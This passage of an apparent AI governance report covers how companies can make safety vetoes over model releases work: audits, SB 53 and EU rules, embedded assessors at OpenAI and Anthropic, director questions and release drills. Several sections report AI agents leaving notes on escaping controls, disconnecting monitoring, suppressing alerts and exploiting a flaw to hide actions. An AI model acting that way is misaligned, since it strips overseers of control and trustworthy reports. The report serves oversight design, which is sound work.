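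A shared-budget agreement also has to cover how long it will last and how the partners can end it. These agreements typically require several months' notice and specify who will take over the staff and any contracts still running. Without such terms, one partner could control the joint fund by threatening to leave in the middle of the year.

The results have been disappointing. In *Health and social care integration* (2017), the National Audit Office examined the Better Care Fund's first year. Local areas had planned to reduce emergency hospital admissions by 106,000, but admissions rose by 87,000. An ageing population and cuts to council budgets probably contributed, so the figures don't show that pooling budgets caused the increase, but they do suggest that pooling wasn't enough to achieve the planned reduction.

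Finance staff reached a similar view several years later. HFMA (2023) told the government that it generally supported pooled budgets but wanted practical problems solved before ministers extended them, such as partners following different tax rules and preparing their accounts on different timetables. The government was still announcing much the same aims for joined-up care, which HFMA took as a sign that the fund had not yet achieved its main purpose. It doubted that changing the legal mechanism alone would make much difference.

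Two AI companies would have less in common than an NHS board and a council. Public bodies serve the same residents, can't move elsewhere and will still have to work together after a dispute. A company might leave a joint project because it expects to win the market alone, or use what it has learned there to compete with its former partner. The AI agreement therefore needs stronger exit terms, including terms on who keeps the model and who pays to finish its safety tests.

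### What to borrow for a jointly funded AI project

Suppose two companies jointly fund a project to develop AI agents. Their funding contract already sets when each payment is due and what happens during a pause. The rules below would also protect the reviewers and provide a way to handle smaller failures.

| Feature | Where it comes from | How the AI project could use it | What it would leave unsolved |
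|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers paid from outside the project | NASA | Both companies fund the reviewers a year ahead; anyone the project pays can advise but not sign | The companies could agree to cut the fund the next year |
| Separate certifications | NASA | One person confirms that the safety tests are adequate, another that the model passed, and a third checks the evidence | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
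| Appeals above the project | NASA | Independent directors from both companies decide, and the model waits until they do | Directors may care more about the schedule |
| A limit on minor failures | Error budgets | Agents get no new permissions once estimated violations exceed the limit | Catastrophic harm, which needs an immediate stop |
| Fees that don't depend on the verdict | Drug reviews | Evaluators receive the same payment whether they approve the model or not | Evaluators may still want to be hired again |
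| A deadline that allows "not ready" | Drug reviews | Reviewers must report by the date, but the model stays unreleased unless they approve it | Pressure to approve in the final days |
| One host for the accounts | Pooled care budgets | One company keeps the accounts and reports to both every quarter, showing how much the safety fund has spent | The host may know more than its partner |
| Overspend and exit terms | Pooled care budgets | The companies share the cost of unforeseen safety work, and one that leaves still pays for tests already under way | Former partners may still become competitors |

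## Checking that the veto works

A company can adopt all of these rules and still ignore them when it launches a model. Directors can check for this by comparing the rules with the company's records of who knew about a problem, when they knew, and who made the decision. Outsiders see few of those records, so they depend on what the law requires the company to publish and on the few independent people the company lets inside.

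### What an internal auditor would examine

Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules. They report to the board, so the managers they check can't suppress the results. Banks and listed companies have long had internal auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone audits AI developers' governance or their compliance with safety frameworks in this way. Outside evaluators had mostly tested particular models.

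A governance audit would cover release gates (the points a model can't pass without approval), how staff escalate problems, and the controls on overrides. In the Monday release example, an auditor could compare when the head of safety signed with when engineers gave the first customer access. She would check that the test results on file came from the version that customers received. If the safety team had objected, she would follow the objection from the first message to the final decision and note who shortened it along the way. For an override, she would look for a signed reason dated before the launch.

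Auditors usually check a sample of decisions, but they could check every decision about a major release. At the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, roughly one major release every 110 days, a developer would make only three or four a year.

Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheaper than model audits and slower to go out of date, because companies seldom change who decides what. The second claim seems too optimistic for frontier developers. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's safety teams both changed in July 2026, so an audit finished in June would have been out of date by August. The auditor should therefore return every year, and also whenever the company changes a decision right or replaces the person who holds it.

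An in-house team can read secret material with less risk of a leak, but its members depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm is more independent, but the company has to show its secrets to people who may also work for competitors. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. The executive would need the same protection from dismissal as the head of safety. At OpenAI, the executive should report to the Safety and Security Committee as well as the company's board, since the job would include checking whether the company obeys that committee.

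An auditor can establish that people followed a rule, but not that the rule is a good one. OpenAI's executives are allowed to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so they could reject it every time and still pass an audit.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company, and how its internal governance ensures that this happens.

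The law doesn't require anyone to hold a veto. But if a company writes a veto into its framework, ignoring it is illegal. Making a materially false statement about having complied is also illegal, unless the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The company can still amend the framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could remove a committee's veto and release a model before publishing the change.

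Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the narrow definition of an incident, a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have counted only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

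Late changes weakened the bill. One cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Another change made companies' risk assessments of internal use confidential. The state receives summaries, usually every three months, but the public doesn't.

The whistleblower rules may help a veto-holder more than the penalties do, because they give directors a source of information besides the executives. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least quarterly. Staff can also go to the attorney general. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace, but finds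 the protections inadequate overall. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from coverage. An engineer outside the safety team who saw executives bypass a veto might not qualify.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under its eighth commitment, they assign responsibility for checking how well they manage the most serious risks, and the results go to the board. They must also give the responsible people suitable staff, money and computing power. This supports a decision right more directly than a duty to publish does, although the company still chooses who has the final say.

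New York's RAISE Act will add more disclosure duties in 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals with internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It would cover much of what an overseer needs, but no court can enforce it.

| Rule | In force | Does it protect a decision right? |
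|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Only one that the company has written into its framework, and only until it amends the framework |
| EU rules and code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Partly, by requiring named responsibilities and resources for them |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No, it mainly requires published safety protocols and incident reports within 72 hours |
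| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | No, the companies can drop it without penalty |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's Preparedness Framework requires at that level. If so, OpenAI had broken a framework that SB 53 required it to follow.

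OpenAI answered that a model needs those safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgment, OpenAI had concluded that this model did not, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led world rankings for completing tasks on its own.

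The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office's November lawsuit is about how OpenAI developed and tested its models, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but the timing is a problem either way. Executives could get around almost any veto by deciding that it doesn't cover a model and explaining why on the day of the release. A director should ask for a dated note interpreting the rule, written by someone outside the release team before the launch was scheduled.

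A complaint like this would probably be harder to bring now. The safeguards in dispute come from the Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI has designated its vaguer Frontier Governance Framework as the one California's law requires.

### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The four organisations that OpenAI admitted as embedded assessors on 16 November 2026 can see much more than outside testers usually do. OpenAI promised them access to its source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But each has a narrow assignment. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

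Six people from Apollo Research are spending four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from them, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. An engineer who knew that executives had ignored a refusal would be unlikely to come forward under these rules.

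METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that scope. It had proposed a broader survey that included an analysis of internal incidents. Transluce has six weeks to study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to learn how test results influence release decisions, which is the closest that any work announced so far comes to examining the veto.

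OpenAI selected all four assessors, so each has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's position is the most awkward, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is good evidence of independence, but OpenAI could make another offer. An assessor's contract should rule out a sale to the developer for a year or two after the work ends.

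The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn object to the whole arrangement. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's.

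The new terms do improve on those of a summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators couldn't disclose where OpenAI had made cuts. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

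Anthropic gives METR more freedom. Since October, six METR employees have had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially.

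METR may report on company practices, so it could investigate whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has ever refused a release and what happened next. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. They could still check three or four release decisions a year if asked.

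### Ten questions about a veto

A director could ask management the questions below and expect documents within a week. An outsider will get fewer answers, and often can only check whether the company has published anything that would let someone else answer them.

| Question | Evidence a director should see | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| What did the overseers refuse, delay or send back in the past year? | Minutes with the model, the reason and the length of the delay | Court testimony, or a yearly list if the company publishes one |
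| How long did each serious incident take to reach the committee? | The time of the first alert and of the message to the committee | Dates in incident reports, which often leave out the committee |
| Who overrode a refusal or adverse advice? | A signed register with reasons, completed before the model went ahead | Whether the company publishes its safety staff's recommendation |
| Did any model go ahead before its approval? | Signature times next to access logs | Accounts from users and former staff, as with Microsoft's test in India |
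| What did the overseers read, and how long did they have? | The papers as sent, including raw test results | Whether members say they saw more than a summary |
| Who works only for the overseers? | Names, a budget and the person who sets their pay | Job advertisements and financial filings |
| Who can dismiss the overseers or decline to reappoint them? | The charter and appointment letters | Public charters and share filings |
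| Who can change or reinterpret the rule during a review? | Dated drafts and legal advice | The changelog next to release dates |
| What lapses when the chief executive or head of safety leaves? | A list of powers showing which belong to a post and which to a person | Whether every post named in the framework has a holder |
| What happens if a decision-maker doesn't answer? | The record of a rehearsal | Whether the framework sets a deadline and a default |

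The time an incident takes to reach the committee is worth measuring for near misses as well as disasters. In August 2026 a group of states listed warnings that they said had preceded the Hugging Face attack. According to press accounts quoted in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and staff had found monitoring systems disconnected in earlier tests. A director should ask when the committee heard about each one. Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff judge how severe an incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams", but the framework doesn't mention telling the committee.

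The company's logs may not be enough to answer the question. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's account in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. An auditor should therefore compare the logs with records that an agent couldn't have edited, such as emails from the organisation it attacked.

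Asking about departures often reveals powers that nobody wrote down. A chief executive may always have waited for the safety team's verdict, although no rule required it, and his successor may not know about the habit. Reorganisations cause similar gaps. OpenAI's May framework lets the Head of Preparedness propose changes to it, but two months later the company divided the Preparedness team's work by subject. The company should have recorded who inherited the right to propose changes.

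### What zero vetoes can mean

If a committee has never blocked a model, that record alone doesn't show whether its veto works. The committee may be useless, or it may be so respected that nobody brings it a model that isn't ready.

Suppose a committee reviews ten models a year, one in ten of the models that reach it is unsafe, and it would block 80 percent of unsafe ones. It has a 43 percent chance of blocking nothing all year. An observer who initially thought the committee was equally likely to work this way or to approve everything should, after a year without a veto, put the chance that it approves everything at 70 percent. If the safety team catches most problems earlier, so that only one in fifty models reaching the committee is unsafe, the figure is 54 percent, barely above the observer's initial 50 percent.

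OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without any public sign of a veto, so a count of vetoes might have missed the company's most important refusal of the year. A high count can also mislead, because a committee might refuse minor updates to appear active, particularly if its members knew outsiders were counting.

A working committee asks for missing data, sends papers back and attaches conditions, and models change as a result. These questions and changes are better evidence that the veto works than a count of formal delays. Kolter's testimony about requests for information is therefore more informative about OpenAI's committee than his count of two formal delays. The directors should worry if the minutes contain no refusals, questions or conditions.

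### Rehearsing a refusal

Directors can test how their committee would respond to a dangerous model before one exists. Twice a year, the company could put a fictional model through its real release system, with the final release step disabled. In one drill, the summary of the test results might look good, but the raw results would include a test in which the model helped a user break into a hospital's network. On Friday afternoon, the head of safety would stop answering her phone. Someone playing an investor would call the chief executive to say that a payment depends on Monday's release.

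The organisers then watch what people do. The deputy may not know that she can sign, or may not have the password. The committee may receive the summary without the raw results. An engineer may discover that the system releases the model even if nobody has signed. The company passes if the model is still unreleased on Monday and somebody with the authority to refuse the release has seen the hospital test.

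In another version, the chief executive resigned that morning and his interim replacement orders the release. This tests whether the safety powers still hold after the chief executive leaves, and whether staff know whose orders to follow.

An emergency stop needs its own rehearsal, preferably in the middle of the night. OpenAI's Control Room acts within seconds of an order, but that helps little if it takes 40 minutes to find someone willing to give one.

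People behave better when they suspect a drill, and they feel less pressure from an investor they know is invented, so only two or three organisers should know the date of a rehearsal. Staff should still know that rehearsals happen, and the organisers need a way to end one before anybody calls a customer or the police. The company should hold an extra rehearsal within a month of appointing a new chief executive or head of safety. An outside assessor should watch, because the people who designed the release procedure will be tempted to explain away its failures.
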